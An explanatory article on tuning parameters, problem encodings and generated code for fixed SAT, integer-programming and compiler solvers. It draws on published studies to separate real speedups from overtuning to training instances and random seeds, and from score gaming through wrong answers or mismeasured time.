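# When tuning inputs to a fixed solver is legitimate optimisation and when it is gaming

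## What it means to tune inputs to a fixed solver

Algorithm configuration is the search for settings that make an existing program perform well on a given kind of problem. The search leaves the program unchanged and varies only its inputs, such as parameter values, flags, the way the problem is written, and sometimes whole pieces of generated code. The *solver* is the fixed procedure whose behaviour the search exploits, and the *tuner* is the person or program that searches. A *configuration* is one complete setting of everything the tuner may choose. An *instance* is one problem for the solver, such as a logical formula or a program to compile.

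People tune solvers because default settings are a compromise. Developers pick defaults that do reasonably well on a broad mix of problems, but any one user's problems are usually narrower. *Beyond the Black Box* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of tuning for integer programming, reports that a poor configuration can lengthen solving time by orders of magnitude.

### Three solvers and their settings

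A SAT solver determines whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*: (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3) and (not x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3). Setting x1 and x2 to true and x3 to false satisfies it. Engineers translate problems from hardware verification and planning into much larger formulas of this kind. A modern solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values follow. If it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause (one more condition on the variables) that rules out the same mistake. It occasionally drops all its guesses and restarts, keeping the clauses it has learned. Much of the solver's speed depends on two open choices, which variable to guess next and when to restart. Glucose 4,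 a well-known SAT solver, has 41 parameters. One sets how often the solver assigns a random value instead of following its heuristic. Two others jointly govern restarts, and Schede, Brandt and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* that careless values for the pair can work against each other.

An integer-programming solver looks for the cheapest plan that meets a list of linear constraints when some quantities, such as trucks or shifts, must be whole numbers. It first simplifies the problem, which is called presolve. It then drops the whole-number requirement, leaving an easier problem whose optimum is a bound on the true one. It also adds constraints ("cuts") that remove fractional solutions without losing any whole-number ones. If a variable still comes out at 2.5, the solver branches into one subproblem where the variable is at most 2 and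 another where it is at least 3. It repeats this, building a tree of subproblems, until the best plan found matches the bound. *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* (2025) traces practical speed to three recurring decisions: which subproblem to open, which cuts to add, and which variable to branch on. Parameters influence all of these. *BenLOC* (2025) lists parameters in the commercial solver COPT that set the strength of cuts and of several heuristics from 0 (off) to 3 (as much as possible), with −1 for the default.

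An optimising compiler translates source code into machine instructions and tries to make the result fast or small without changing what the program does. It works through a series of transformation passes, such as one that copies the body of a short function into the place that calls it. *WarmTuner* (2026) divides research on tuning compilers into choosing flags and ordering passes. Both involve a huge number of possibilities. *GroupTuner* (2025) counts over 200 optimisation options in GCC, the GNU compiler, which gives more than 2^200 combinations. *AutoPass* (2026) counts over 100 transformation passes in LLVM 17, another major compiler, and these can also be run in different orders. One setting can also cancel another. For example, at GCC's lowest optimisation level, most passes stay off even when the user requests them by name.

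Some settings change the problem being solved as well as the speed. *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2014) tuned the integer-programming solver CPLEX, which then had 159 user-specifiable parameters, and excluded every one that alters the problem, for example by changing the numerical accuracy of a solution. The remaining 63 parameters still allowed about 10^37 distinct configurations. The compiler GCC has a setting that can change the problem, the -Ofast flag, which according to the manual page *Options That Control Optimization* enables optimisations "not valid for all standard-compliant programs". Whoever includes -Ofast among a tuner's options makes it possible, before the search begins, for the tuner to return a faster program that computes something slightly different.

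### The configuration problem

Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, state the task with four ingredients: a solver A, a configuration space Θ, a set of instances Π, and a cost c(θ, π), which is what it costs to run A with configuration θ on instance π. The cost is usually runtime. The tuner looks for

θ* ∈ arg min over θ in Θ of Σ c(θ, π), summed over all π in Π,

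that is, a configuration whose total cost over the instances is as low as possible.

The set Π stands in for the future problems the user cares about, which Schede and colleagues model as a probability distribution over all possible instances. Nobody knows that distribution, so tuning uses a sample and relies on it resembling the rest. The tuner also uses the same instances to pick the winner and to score it, so the score is biased, usually in the winner's favour. Hutter and colleagues therefore kept half of their instances as *held-out instances*, which, along with fresh random seeds, they kept away from the tuner and used only for the final evaluation.

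Runtime needs one more convention, because some runs would never finish. Every run has a *cutoff*, a time after which it stops and counts as unsolved. PAR-k, the penalised average runtime, is the mean runtime over all runs, with each unsolved run counted as k times the cutoff. Take a cutoff of 300 seconds and three runs, of which one takes 20 seconds, one takes 40 and one times out:

PAR-10 = (20 + 40 + 10 × 300) / 3 = 1,020 seconds, and PAR-2 = (20 + 40 + 2 × 300) / 3 = 220 seconds.

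Tuners usually minimise PAR-10. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page for 2026 prescribes PAR-2 with a limit of 5,000 seconds in the main track. The timeout penalty and the cutoff both affect which configuration ranks first.

### Once round the loop

A tuner cannot compute the sum in advance, so it has to run the solver, check the result and try again, typically thousands of times.

Each pass starts with a choice of configuration, instance and, for a randomised solver, random seed. The results can mislead if the instances are unlike those the user will meet later, or if a seed happens to suit one configuration. Hutter and colleagues compare two configurations only on identical pairs of instance and seed, so that neither wins because it was given easier problems.

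Then code called the *harness* runs the solver, limits its time and memory, measures its performance and reports the score. The harness should kill the run at the cutoff. If it reports a timeout but leaves the solver running, the abandoned runs pile up and slow everything else on the machine, including runs still being measured.

A *checker* is a separate piece of code that verifies the solver's answer. It can easily verify a solution to a satisfiable formula by substituting the proposed values. A claim that no solution exists is harder to verify, and early SAT solvers offered no way to do it. Since the 2010s, solvers have been able to write compact proofs that an independent program can check, and the SAT Competition's main track now requires certificates for both kinds of answer. Many tuning set-ups have no checker, so they score a quick wrong answer the same as a quick correct one.

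The harness also measures the solver's runtime. Eggensperger and colleagues have encountered solvers that reported their own runtimes incorrectly, sometimes as negative numbers. Finally, the tuner compares the new configuration's cost with that of the best one so far, keeps the better configuration, and repeats the process until its budget runs out.

The benchmark's identity and the particular machine and software version stay the same across all the passes, and they can mislead just as badly. If a tuner or its configuration can identify the benchmark, it can adapt to the test instead of the problem. The gain may also exist only on that machine and software version. Luo and colleagues, whose tuner is a language-model agent that reads the solver's logs, put some of these parts outside the agent's control. Separate code handles the timing, the cutoff and the final selection, and the agent is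 not given the name of the instance.

Tuners differ mostly in how they choose the next configuration. Local search, as in ParamILS, changes one parameter at a time, keeps improvements, and makes a random jump when no single change helps. Racing, as in irace, tests many candidates on a growing set of instances and drops those that perform worse. Model-based search, as in SMAC, fits a statistical model to past runs and uses it to predict which configurations are promising. In evolution by language models, a model writes new candidate programs, and an external evaluator runs them and selects among them. *MILP-Evo* (2026) traces this pattern to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

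### The same formula for flags, encodings and code

θ does not have to be a list of numbers. In compiler tuning, θ is a set of compiler flags, π is a program to compile, and c is the compiled program's running time. The fixed procedure then includes not only the compiler but also the machine that runs the program and the code that times it.

The encoding of a problem is also an input that can be tuned. One can express the same scheduling task as many different formulas, all with the same solutions, and a solver may be fast on one and slow on another. The effect is hard to predict. Adding m auxiliary variables to a formula with n variables increases the number of possible assignments from 2^n to 2^(n+m), yet Fichte and colleagues note that it can speed up the search, because the formula then needs fewer clauses. Even the order of clauses in a file matters, though it has no logical meaning;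 *On the Configuration of More and Less Expressive Logic Programs* (2022) treats that order as a way to control a SAT solver without changing its parameters. In *FormuEvo* (2026), language models write alternative formulations of an integer program, and the system runs each on a fixed solver over a set of instances and scores it on a form of average runtime. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) does much the same for constraint models, a higher-level way of stating such problems, and feeds the measured runtimes back to the language model. Changing the encoding carries a risk that changing parameters mostly does not. A faulty translation poses a different and perhaps easier problem, and a checker that tests answers only against the translated version will not detect the error.

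Θ is largest for generated code. Here θ is the text of a program, such as a GPU kernel (a small routine that runs on a graphics processor), π is an input of a given size, and c is the measured time. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several recent systems that evolve such kernels, including K-Search and KernelFoundry. When tuning parameters, Θ contains only what the solver's developers chose to expose, but with free-form code it contains almost anything that compiles, including code that interferes with the timer.

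### When exploiting the solver is the job

Gaming a test usually means exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the task. When tuning inputs to a fixed solver, exploiting the solver is the task, so it is not gaming in itself. For example, if restarting every 37 conflicts suits a company's formulas, a tuner that finds this setting has done its job, even if nobody can explain why it works. The tuner need not have an explanation either, since most tuners see only a configuration and a score. Both good and bad tuning exploit the solver, so any objection has to be about whether the score still tracks what the user wanted from it.

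A hypothetical chip maker runs a SAT solver every night to look for design errors. Its tuner finds that restarting less often halves the average solving time. The answers pass an independent checker, and next month's formulas also take half as long. This is a real gain over the old configuration, however odd the setting, but it doesn't show that the solver beats a rival. That comparison would require giving the rival the same tuning effort, as Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) insist in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*.

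Now suppose the tuner tries five thousand configurations on only twenty formulas. It selects one whose random choices happen to lead to an early solution on three of them. Every answer is correct and the runtimes are measured accurately, but on next month's formulas this configuration is slower than one the tuner had already found and discarded. Selecting a configuration for a gain on the tuning data that does not carry over to new data is called *overtuning*.

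Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define overtuning for the related problem of tuning machine-learning methods. It is the test error of the configuration finally chosen minus the lowest test error among all the configurations that were the best so far at some point in the search. For a solver, running time can take the place of test error. Suppose three configurations lead in turn, with average times of 100, 80 and 60 seconds on the tuning formulas and 105, 85 and 95 on new ones. The overtuning is 95 − 85 = 10 seconds, because the second configuration was faster on new formulas than the third, which was chosen. The chosen configuration also takes 35 seconds longer on new formulas than on the tuning formulas, but some gap of this kind is normal and can appear even when the tuner has picked the best configuration it found.

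In a third version of the story, the tuner finds a rare combination of settings that triggers a bug, and the solver reports "no solution" within a second on formulas that do have one. The average time drops sharply, but the chip maker now believes that its designs contain no errors, which is worse than having no solver. This is *gaming*, which means raising the score through something it was not meant to reward, such as wrong answers, mismeasured time or recognition of the test. Gaming requires no intent, since a blind search over parameters can do it.

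Eggensperger and colleagues use the word "over-tuning" broadly enough to include solver bugs and resource limits. Bugs are worth naming separately because catching them can take a different test. Testing on new formulas exposes a configuration that was merely lucky, because the luck does not repeat. It may not expose a bug, since the solver can wrongly return "no solution" just as quickly on the new formulas and preserve the false speedup. Catching the bug takes a *held-out procedure*, a part of the evaluation that the tuner never had access to. Here, a checker for the solver's answers would be enough.

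## Real speedups from exploiting how a solver behaves

A solver's *performance profile* is how fast or how well it does on different inputs while answering correctly. On hard problems the profile is very uneven. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2013 competition in which the SAT solver Clasp, with its default settings, proved all 250 formulas in one family unsolvable, each within five minutes. It found no solutions in another family, where all 250 formulas had one. Gnovelty+GCwa solved 242 of the solvable formulas and none of the others. It repeatedly changes values in a trial assignment, so it can find a solution but can never prove that none exists. Changing a single solver's settings can make nearly as large a difference, and tuning exploits this.

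### Why small choices matter so much

The order in which a solver branches on variables can greatly change its runtime but not its answer, because the solver examines both values of a variable if it has to. Suppose a formula has 60 variables and the solver starts by setting one of them to the wrong value. Before it can undo that choice, it has to rule out all 2^59 assignments in that half of the search. Learned clauses usually eliminate most of them in bulk, but how quickly depends on the choices that follow.

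Even rounding can affect how long a solver takes. *Boosting Verification by Automatic Tuning of Decision Procedures* (Hutter, Babić and colleagues, 2007) reports a formula that the SAT solver Spear solved in 0.34 seconds with 80-bit arithmetic, but had still not solved after 6,000 seconds with 64-bit arithmetic on the same processor. The difference in rounding slightly changed the scores that Spear uses to pick its next variable, and the two searches soon diverged.

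Integer-programming solvers behave the same way. *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (Lodi and Tramontani, 2013) describes a sports-scheduling problem that CPLEX solved without branching on a Linux machine. On a machine running AIX, another operating system, the same code needed a tree of 1,426 subproblems. The paper traces such differences largely to ties. A solver ranks its options by a score, and when several options score the same, it usually takes the first. Reordering the variables or constraints therefore changes the search but not the problem. The team that built the benchmark library MIPLIB 2010 shuffled 67 models 100 times each and ran the solver SCIP on every version. On every model, the slowest run took at least 1.29 times as long as the fastest, and on one model it took 915 times as long.

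*Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with users of SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to formulas with arithmetic and other theories. This instability ranked second among more than 100 complaints, and many users said they would accept a slower solver if it were more consistent.

Some of the variation in runtime is systematic. If a restart policy suits the structure of a company's formulas, it will probably suit next month's formulas too. The rest is luck. A column order that happens to help one model is no more likely than any other to help the next. Choosing a configuration in advance can exploit only the systematic variation.

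Luck can easily look like a speedup. Lodi and Tramontani describe an experiment in which Matteo Fischetti and Michele Monaci selected 38 integer programs on which CPLEX was slow. To each they added a constraint that is always true: a sum of non-negative variables must be at least −1. They made nine versions, each with the variables in a different order, and CPLEX was faster on average in eight of them, by up to 25%. The constraint's only effect was to change the order in which CPLEX loaded the variables. But Fischetti and Monaci had selected the problems for being slow in their original order, so that order was probably unlucky for many of them, and almost any reshuffle would have helped.

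### Tuning Spear for two kinds of formula

Domagoj Babić wrote Spear to work with Calysto, a program that looks for bugs in other software by generating formulas for a solver to check. He spent a week speeding up Spear by hand, partly by adjusting about twenty search parameters. He and his colleagues then tuned Spear with ParamILS, the local-search tuner. By then Spear had 26 parameters, with 8.34 × 10^17 possible configurations.

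Hutter and colleagues tuned the solver separately for two sets of formulas, 754 from hardware verification at IBM and 604 from Calysto. They used half of each set for tuning and the other half for testing. They ran ten copies of the tuner in parallel for two or three days and kept the configuration that did best on the tuning half.

The average time on the hardware test formulas fell from 341 seconds to 75, a factor of 4.5. The average on the software formulas fell from 787 seconds to 1.35, a factor of more than 500. These averages exclude the formulas that the default configuration failed to solve, including four software formulas on which it ran for 10,000 seconds. The tuned configuration solved every software formula in under 20 seconds.

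Part of the factor of 500 comes from Spear's weak defaults. Babić had set them using a few fairly easy formulas, and they did badly on hard ones. MiniSAT 2.0, a leading solver of the time, averaged 161 seconds on the same software test set without tuning, so tuned Spear was still about 100 times as fast as MiniSAT.

The winning settings also made some sense in hindsight. For the software formulas, they used very frequent restarts, the first after only 50 conflicts, and no random choices. They also tried "false" first for every variable. Calysto's formulas encode whether a program could follow a null pointer, which is a pointer with the value zero, so trying "false" first tests the null values early. For the hardware formulas, the winning settings used less frequent restarts and about 5% random choices at the start. These explanations suggest that the gain came from structure that future formulas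 of the same kind will share.

Tuning also affected the solver's design. Babić had considered removing a technique for eliminating variables and clauses because it did not help consistently, but he kept it after the tuner found settings that made it useful.

### Commercial integer-programming solvers

Tuning might help less with products whose developers have spent years choosing the defaults than it did with Spear, a young solver. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, in *Automated Configuration of Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2010), tested this on the commercial solvers CPLEX, which had 76 parameters to tune, and Gurobi, and on the free solver lpsolve. They again kept half of each problem set for testing. For each combination of solver and problem set, they ran ParamILS ten times, with two days of computing time per run and a cutoff of 300 seconds. Some combinations of settings triggered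 bugs, so they compared the solvers' answers with reference solutions and gave wrong answers an infinite penalty.

The table shows how many times faster the tuned solver was on the test instances, counting only those that both the default and tuned configurations solved within 24 hours.

| Problem set | CPLEX | Gurobi | lpsolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines | 1.98 | not run | not run |
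| Knapsack problems | 3.03 | 1.20 | 1 (no gain) |
| Small auctions | 2.13 | 1.71 | 5.56 |
| Large auctions | 5.16 | 1.41 | 153 |
| Production lot sizes | 3.94 | 1.25 | 27.4 |
| Shift scheduling | 2.46 | 1.75 | 1 (no gain) |
| Wildlife corridors | 52.3 | 2.33 | 34.6 |

The wildlife problems come from planning a corridor for grizzly bears in the Northern Rockies. CPLEX took 851 seconds on average with its default settings and 16 seconds after tuning. CPLEX's own tuning tool, which tries a short list of ready-made configurations, used its full two days on these problems and returned the defaults.

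The gains for Gurobi were much smaller. Its speedup on the knapsack problems fell from 2.17 times on the training half to 1.20 times on the test half, largely because of a single hard instance. Tuning lpsolve failed on the knapsack and shift-scheduling problems because none of the thousands of tuning runs solved one within 300 seconds, so the tuner had no basis for comparing configurations.

### A competition for tuned solvers

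The main SAT Competition runs solvers with default settings their developers supply. The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge, held in 2013 and 2014, ranked them after tuning. The organisers tuned each entrant separately for each family of formulas, for two days on four or five processor cores. They picked the configuration that did best on the training formulas and ran only that one on the test formulas. Each family had at least 250 test formulas, and the developers did not know in advance which families the organisers would use. A run counted as a timeout if it crashed, exceeded five minutes or gave an answer that the organisers' software found to be wrong. The software could check a proposed solution but not a claim that no solution existed.

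Tuning changed the rankings. Lingeling would have come fourth in the 2013 industrial track with its default settings, but it won after tuning cut its timeouts from 136 to 115. In one of the 2014 tracks, tuning moved Clasp from fifth of six to first and cut its timeouts from 211 to 102. On that track's N-Rooks family, Clasp went from 81 timeouts to none.

ProbSAT, a small solver with nine parameters, gained the most from tuning. With its defaults it solved none of the 250 test formulas in one family, and after tuning it solved all of them in under two seconds on average. But two other solvers, CSCCSat2014 and YalSAT, already solved all 250 with their defaults, so tuning had mostly repaired ProbSAT settings that were wrong for this family. Over the whole track of 750 formulas, tuned ProbSAT left four unsolved, compared with five for the best untuned solver.

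Hutter and colleagues attribute the gains to the defaults being a compromise that doesn't exploit the peculiarities of each family. To see when tuning helps, they tried 100 random configurations of Clasp on two families, N-Rooks and LABS. About 20 beat the default on N-Rooks, but none did on LABS, where the competition's tuning had made Clasp slightly worse, with 93 timeouts instead of 87. Lingeling also gained little on hardware formulas similar to those its developer had used to set the defaults. The size of a speedup therefore depends heavily on how poorly the default suits the problems being solved.

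### Rewriting the formula

Tuning the encoding can also bring large gains. *ShinkaEvolve in Action* (Akiba, 2025) describes a case from the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, which allows any language and any tool. Akiba, who works at Sakana AI, won the contest with a group of friends called Team Unagi.

The task was to work out the layout of an unknown maze from ambiguous clues, using as few queries as possible. The team's program turned all the clues into one logical formula, and a SAT solver looked for a layout that fitted them. This worked for small mazes but became too slow for large ones.

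The team gave the encoding program to ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's system for evolving code with language models, and set it to minimise solving time. After 320 trials, which cost about $60, solving time had fallen from 2.86 seconds to 0.44 for a maze with 18 rooms and from 127 seconds to 13 for one with 24.

The most important change was a new kind of variable. The original encoding had variables for statements such as "door 1 of room A connects to door 2 of room B". ShinkaEvolve added variables for statements such as "door 1 of room A leads to room B", which don't specify the door in room B. If every room has d doors, the original encoding needs d variables to cover the ways door 1 of room A might lead to room B. With the new variable, the solver can rule out all d at once. It can also decide which rooms are connected before it works out which doors connect them.

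Akiba gives only one before-and-after pair of times for each maze size, which is weak evidence when solvers are this erratic. But luck is an unlikely explanation, because the new encoding also made mazes with 30 rooms solvable in a realistic time, which had been impossible before, and the team later used the same idea by hand in a solver for different problems. The team also used the faster formulas in its contest entries and its score went up, which is some outside evidence that the formulas still described the right maze.

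### Making use of luck

A solver can benefit from luck if it can detect a lucky start early enough. Fischetti and Monaci (2014), in *Exploiting Erraticism in Search*, treat a solver's sensitivity to starting conditions as an opportunity instead of a defect. Lodi and Tramontani describe the resulting algorithm, bet-and-run.

When an integer-programming solver drops the whole-number requirement, the easier problem usually has many equally good solutions, and nobody knows how to tell which is the best place to start branching. Bet-and-run generates several of these solutions at random and starts a search from each. It stops each search after at most five subproblems, compares the searches on eight indicators of progress, and continues only the most promising one. If one of the short searches finishes, the algorithm stops. All the searches are for the same problem, so the choice between them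 affects only the solving time.

Choosing the fastest run afterwards is very different. Hans Mittelmann, who maintains a public benchmark of optimisation solvers, ran CPLEX on 87 models with its default random seed and then with five others. The default seed averaged 50.6 seconds, and taking the fastest of the other five for each model cut the average to 29.9 seconds. For Gurobi, the same selection cut the average from 43.7 seconds to 30.1. No user could have obtained those times, because finding the fastest seed for a new model means running the others as well.

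Suppose five variants of a search would take 20, 50, 50, 60 and 70 seconds, an average of 50. Someone who runs all five to the end and reports the best will report 20 seconds, although the runs took 250 in total. If bet-and-run instead gives each variant a 2-second trial and continues one of them, the four abandoned trials take 8 seconds. The total is then 28 seconds if the algorithm picks the fastest variant and 58 if it picks one of the 50-second variants.

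In general, with k variants, trials of s seconds and an average runtime of μ, the method saves time only if

average runtime of the chosen variant < μ − (k − 1)s.

In the example, the chosen variant has to average less than 42 seconds to save time. Picking at random would take 58 seconds in total on average, which is worse than running a single variant from the start, so any saving must come from predicting during the solve which search will finish early. If the reported time includes the abandoned trials, it is the time a user would wait.

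Ksample, a related algorithm by Fischetti and other colleagues, makes ten preliminary runs of CPLEX without branching and passes the cuts and solutions they find to a final run. This made runtimes noticeably more consistent. The experiments were meant to study consistency, so the comparison left out the time spent on the preliminary runs. The results therefore do not establish that the whole procedure saves time.

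### Good for one job

A hospital that tunes a solver on its own staff rosters will get a configuration suited to its wards, shift lengths and rest rules. The same configuration may be useless for another hospital or an airline, which is fine as long as nobody claims it works there too. The *scope of a claim* is the set of instances, machines and versions for which a tuned result is said to hold, and here the scope is one hospital's rosters.

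Eggensperger and colleagues argue that a tuned configuration is always specialised to the instances and performance measure used to tune it. The Spear experiments show that tuning for a narrower set of instances can make a solver much faster. Before tuning for each set separately, Hutter and colleagues had tuned Spear on a mixture of formulas, mostly industrial ones from earlier competitions. On the software formulas, that general configuration was about 78 times as fast as the defaults. Tuning for those formulas alone made Spear faster by a further factor of 24.

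The choice of performance measure matters in the same way. A hospital may need a decent roster within ten seconds more than proof that a roster is the best possible. In their integer-programming study, Hutter and colleagues separately tuned CPLEX to find the best plan it could within ten seconds. Tuning reduced the share of wildlife problems for which CPLEX found no valid plan in that time from 28% with the default settings to 1%.

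Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) observe in *Hydra-MIP* that no single configuration is generally strong across a varied and unpredictable mix of problems. Their system builds several configurations and selects among them for each problem. The hospital does not need several configurations as long as its rosters stay much the same. If it moves from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts, it should test its configuration again and may have to retune.

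## Overtuning to training instances and random seeds

A tuner picks its best configuration and scores it on the same training instances, so luck improves the score even if every answer is correct and every runtime is accurate. The size of this error depends mainly on how many configurations the tuner tries and how many instances it runs them on.

### How much luck adds to a score

Suppose a tuner tries k configurations that all have the same average runtime over the user's future problems. It runs each on n instances and takes the mean runtime. If runtimes vary between instances with standard deviation s, each mean varies around the true average with standard deviation σ = s/√n. Some of the k means fall below the true average, and the tuner picks the configuration with the lowest mean.

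To see how low it is likely to be, let X₁, ..., X_k be the amounts by which the means fall below the true average, and let M be the largest of them. Assume that each X follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then for any positive number λ,

e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ E[e^(λX₁)] + ... + E[e^(λX_k)] = k e^(λ²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The second holds because e^(λM) is one of the terms in the sum and the others are positive. The last step is the standard formula for a normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln k)/σ, and then

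E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln k) = s√((2 ln k)/n).

With s = 50 seconds, n = 25 and k = 1,000, σ is 10 seconds and the bound is 37 seconds. If the errors are independent, the exact expected value is about 32 seconds. If every configuration really takes 100 seconds, the tuner will report a best time of about 68 seconds.

This worsens only slowly as the search gets longer. Trying a million configurations instead of a thousand raises the bound from 37 seconds to 53. Using four times as many instances halves the bound.

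The illusion is also smaller if every configuration runs on the same instances, because a hard sample then slows all of them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, for example, the expected 32 seconds falls to 16. However, runtimes are rarely close to normally distributed, and rare but very long runs are easy to miss. A configuration that times out on 4% of a company's formulas has a 36% chance of showing no timeouts on a sample of 25.

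When the configurations are not equally good, luck can also make the tuner choose a worse one. Suppose one of the thousand really is 10 seconds faster than the rest. With the same figures and independent errors, it has the lowest mean, and so is chosen, less than 2% of the time. Real tuners reduce this risk by giving more runs to promising configurations, but they don't remove it.

Vermetten, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration of Evolutionary Algorithms*. They took the last 33 configurations that the tuner irace had generated on each of 24 mathematical test functions, and ran each configuration 200 times to establish how good it really was. Then they repeatedly drew small samples from those runs and picked the configuration with the best sample mean. Even with 50 runs per configuration, the winner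 was at least 10% worse than the true best on some functions. On one function, every configuration had occasional very bad runs, but a small sample often contained none of them, so the configuration looked better than it was.

The number k includes whatever people try by hand. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that machine learning users often try several ways of preparing their data without realising that this is tuning too. Their evaluation then doesn't account for those trials, so the reported performance is too high. The same applies to someone who tries four encodings of a scheduling problem, keeps the fastest and then starts an automatic search over the solver's parameters using the same instances.

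### Three benchmarks

Gains carry over much better on some benchmarks than on others. Eggensperger and colleagues compared training and test performance on three benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the configurations rank in the same order on both sets and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

On N-Rooks, the family on which tuning had removed all of Clasp's timeouts, the correlation between training and test performance was 0.99. The tuner, SMAC, set 75 parameters using 484 training formulas, and the test set had 351. Almost any configuration that was better on the training set was also better on the test set, so training scores were a reliable basis for choosing configurations.

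For Lingeling on a mixed set of industrial formulas, the correlation was only 0.15 among the tuned configurations. SMAC made Lingeling faster on the training formulas, but the gain did not carry over to the test formulas. Eggensperger and colleagues had reconstructed this benchmark from an earlier study, which put the formulas that reference solvers could not solve within the cutoff into the test set and used the rest for training. SMAC therefore tuned Lingeling on easier problems than those in the test set, and more runs on the training formulas would not have fixed that mismatch.

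The 0.15 figure probably exaggerates the contrast with N-Rooks a little, because it covers only configurations that SMAC had already selected as good, and small errors can change the order of scores that are close together. The lack of improvement on the test formulas is stronger evidence.

When SMAC tuned Clasp on LABS, a family of formulas about binary sequences, it chose a configuration that was slower than the default even on the full training set. SMAC replaces its current best configuration before the new one has run on every training formula, and in this case performance on the formulas it had used did not predict performance on the others well. With twice as many SMAC runs and five times the budget, training performance improved slightly, but test performance still did not. Eggensperger and colleagues found this surprising because all the formulas came from one family. Among the best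 fifth of randomly chosen configurations, the correlation between training and test scores was 0.42.

Newer and broader results suggest that severe cases are uncommon for solvers. Anastacio (2026), in *Sampling strategies in automated algorithm configuration*, ran up to seven tuners on 20 benchmarks for SAT, integer programming, planning and route-finding. The correlation between training and test scores ranged from 0.6 to more than 0.9, except when an older version of SMAC tuned CPLEX on the CLS benchmark. In that case, SMAC kept many configurations that did well in training and badly on the test set, but the typical final result was still better than the default, with a score of 1.24 against 1.71 (lower is better).

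LABS was again difficult in Anastacio's experiments, but not for every solver. The older SMAC typically worsened Clasp's score from 707 with the defaults to 744, while ParamILS improved it to 686. Every tuner improved the score of another SAT solver, SpToRiss, from 811 with the defaults to typically between 738 and 752.

### Tuning to a random seed

Many solvers make random choices, and the seed is the number that determines them. Developers often fix the seed so they can repeat a run exactly. If a tuner uses only one seed, it may pick a configuration that happens to work well with that seed.

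Eggensperger and colleagues isolated this effect with Saps, a SAT solver that starts from a trial assignment and repeatedly changes it. They tuned and tested Saps on the same formula, which encodes the problem of completing a partly filled grid without repeating a symbol in any row or column. Only the random seeds differed between training and testing. The researchers counted search steps instead of seconds, which ruled out timing errors.

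The experimenters compared four versions of SMAC. Three tested every configuration on a fixed set of 1, 10 or 100 seeds, and the fourth used SMAC's standard method, which gives the best configurations more seeds as the search goes on. They ran each version ten times and tested the resulting configurations on 1,000 new seeds. With one seed, SMAC improved quickly and reached the best training score, but the gain did not carry over to the new seeds. With 10 or 100 seeds, it was slower but its results carried over better. The standard method was fast and did best on the new seeds.

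The extreme case is letting the tuner choose the seed. If the solver's random choices have nothing to do with the problem, all seeds are equally good in the long run. The derivation above then applies exactly to a search over 1,000 seeds, and none of the apparent gain is real. Eggensperger and colleagues advise leaving the seed, and any parameter with a similar effect, out of the configuration space.

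Eggensperger and colleagues concede that tuning the seed could in principle help if the user keeps that seed for all future runs and has enough instances to show that the gain extends to new ones. For example, a company's formulas might all come from one program, so that variable 17 always means "machine 3 is on". A seed that makes the solver start with variable 17 set to true might then help on every formula. The solver with that seed is a slightly different program that suits the company's numbering, although renumbering the variables would destroy the gain. Eggensperger and colleagues think that the risk of misuse outweighs any such benefit. That is sensible as a general rule, but the exception shows that tuning a seed is not cheating in itself. A tuned seed should be judged like any other setting, by whether it still helps on instances that were not used to choose it.

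Testing on new seeds is also an easy way to detect overtuning early, because seeds are unlimited even when instances are scarce. A configuration that fails on new seeds will probably fail on new instances too.

### Overtuning and two related quantities

Schneider and colleagues distinguish overtuning from two related quantities. Let θ*ₜ be the configuration that leads after t trials. Write tune(θ) for a configuration's average cost on the tuning data and test(θ) for its true average cost on new data. Then, after t trials:

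- overtuning = test(θ*ₜ) − the lowest test(θ) among all leaders so far
- meta-overfitting = test(θ*ₜ) − tune(θ*ₜ)
- test regret = test(θ*ₜ) − the lowest test(θ) among all configurations tried so far

The earlier example, in which three configurations led in turn, needs one more configuration to show the difference. The new one, C, never leads.

| Configuration, in order of trial | Seconds on tuning formulas | Seconds on new formulas | Took the lead? |
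|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 105 | yes |
| B | 80 | 85 | yes |
| C | 90 | 70 | no |
| D | 60 | 95 | yes |

The tuner returns D. Overtuning is still 10 seconds, and meta-overfitting is the 35-second gap between D's two times. Test regret is 95 − 70 = 25 seconds, because C had the lowest test time of the configurations tried, although the tuner had no data showing this.

Overtuning requires a gap between some leader's two scores. But if the gap is the same for every configuration, their order doesn't change and there is no overtuning. In the example of a thousand equally good configurations, meta-overfitting is about 32 seconds and overtuning is zero, so the user misjudges the chosen configuration's speed but loses nothing by choosing it.

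To compare different searches, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement that any leader made over the starting configuration. In the table this is 10/(105 − 85) = 0.5, so half of that improvement was lost. A value of 1 means all of it was lost, and a value above 1, which they call severe, means the tuner returned a configuration worse than the one it started with.

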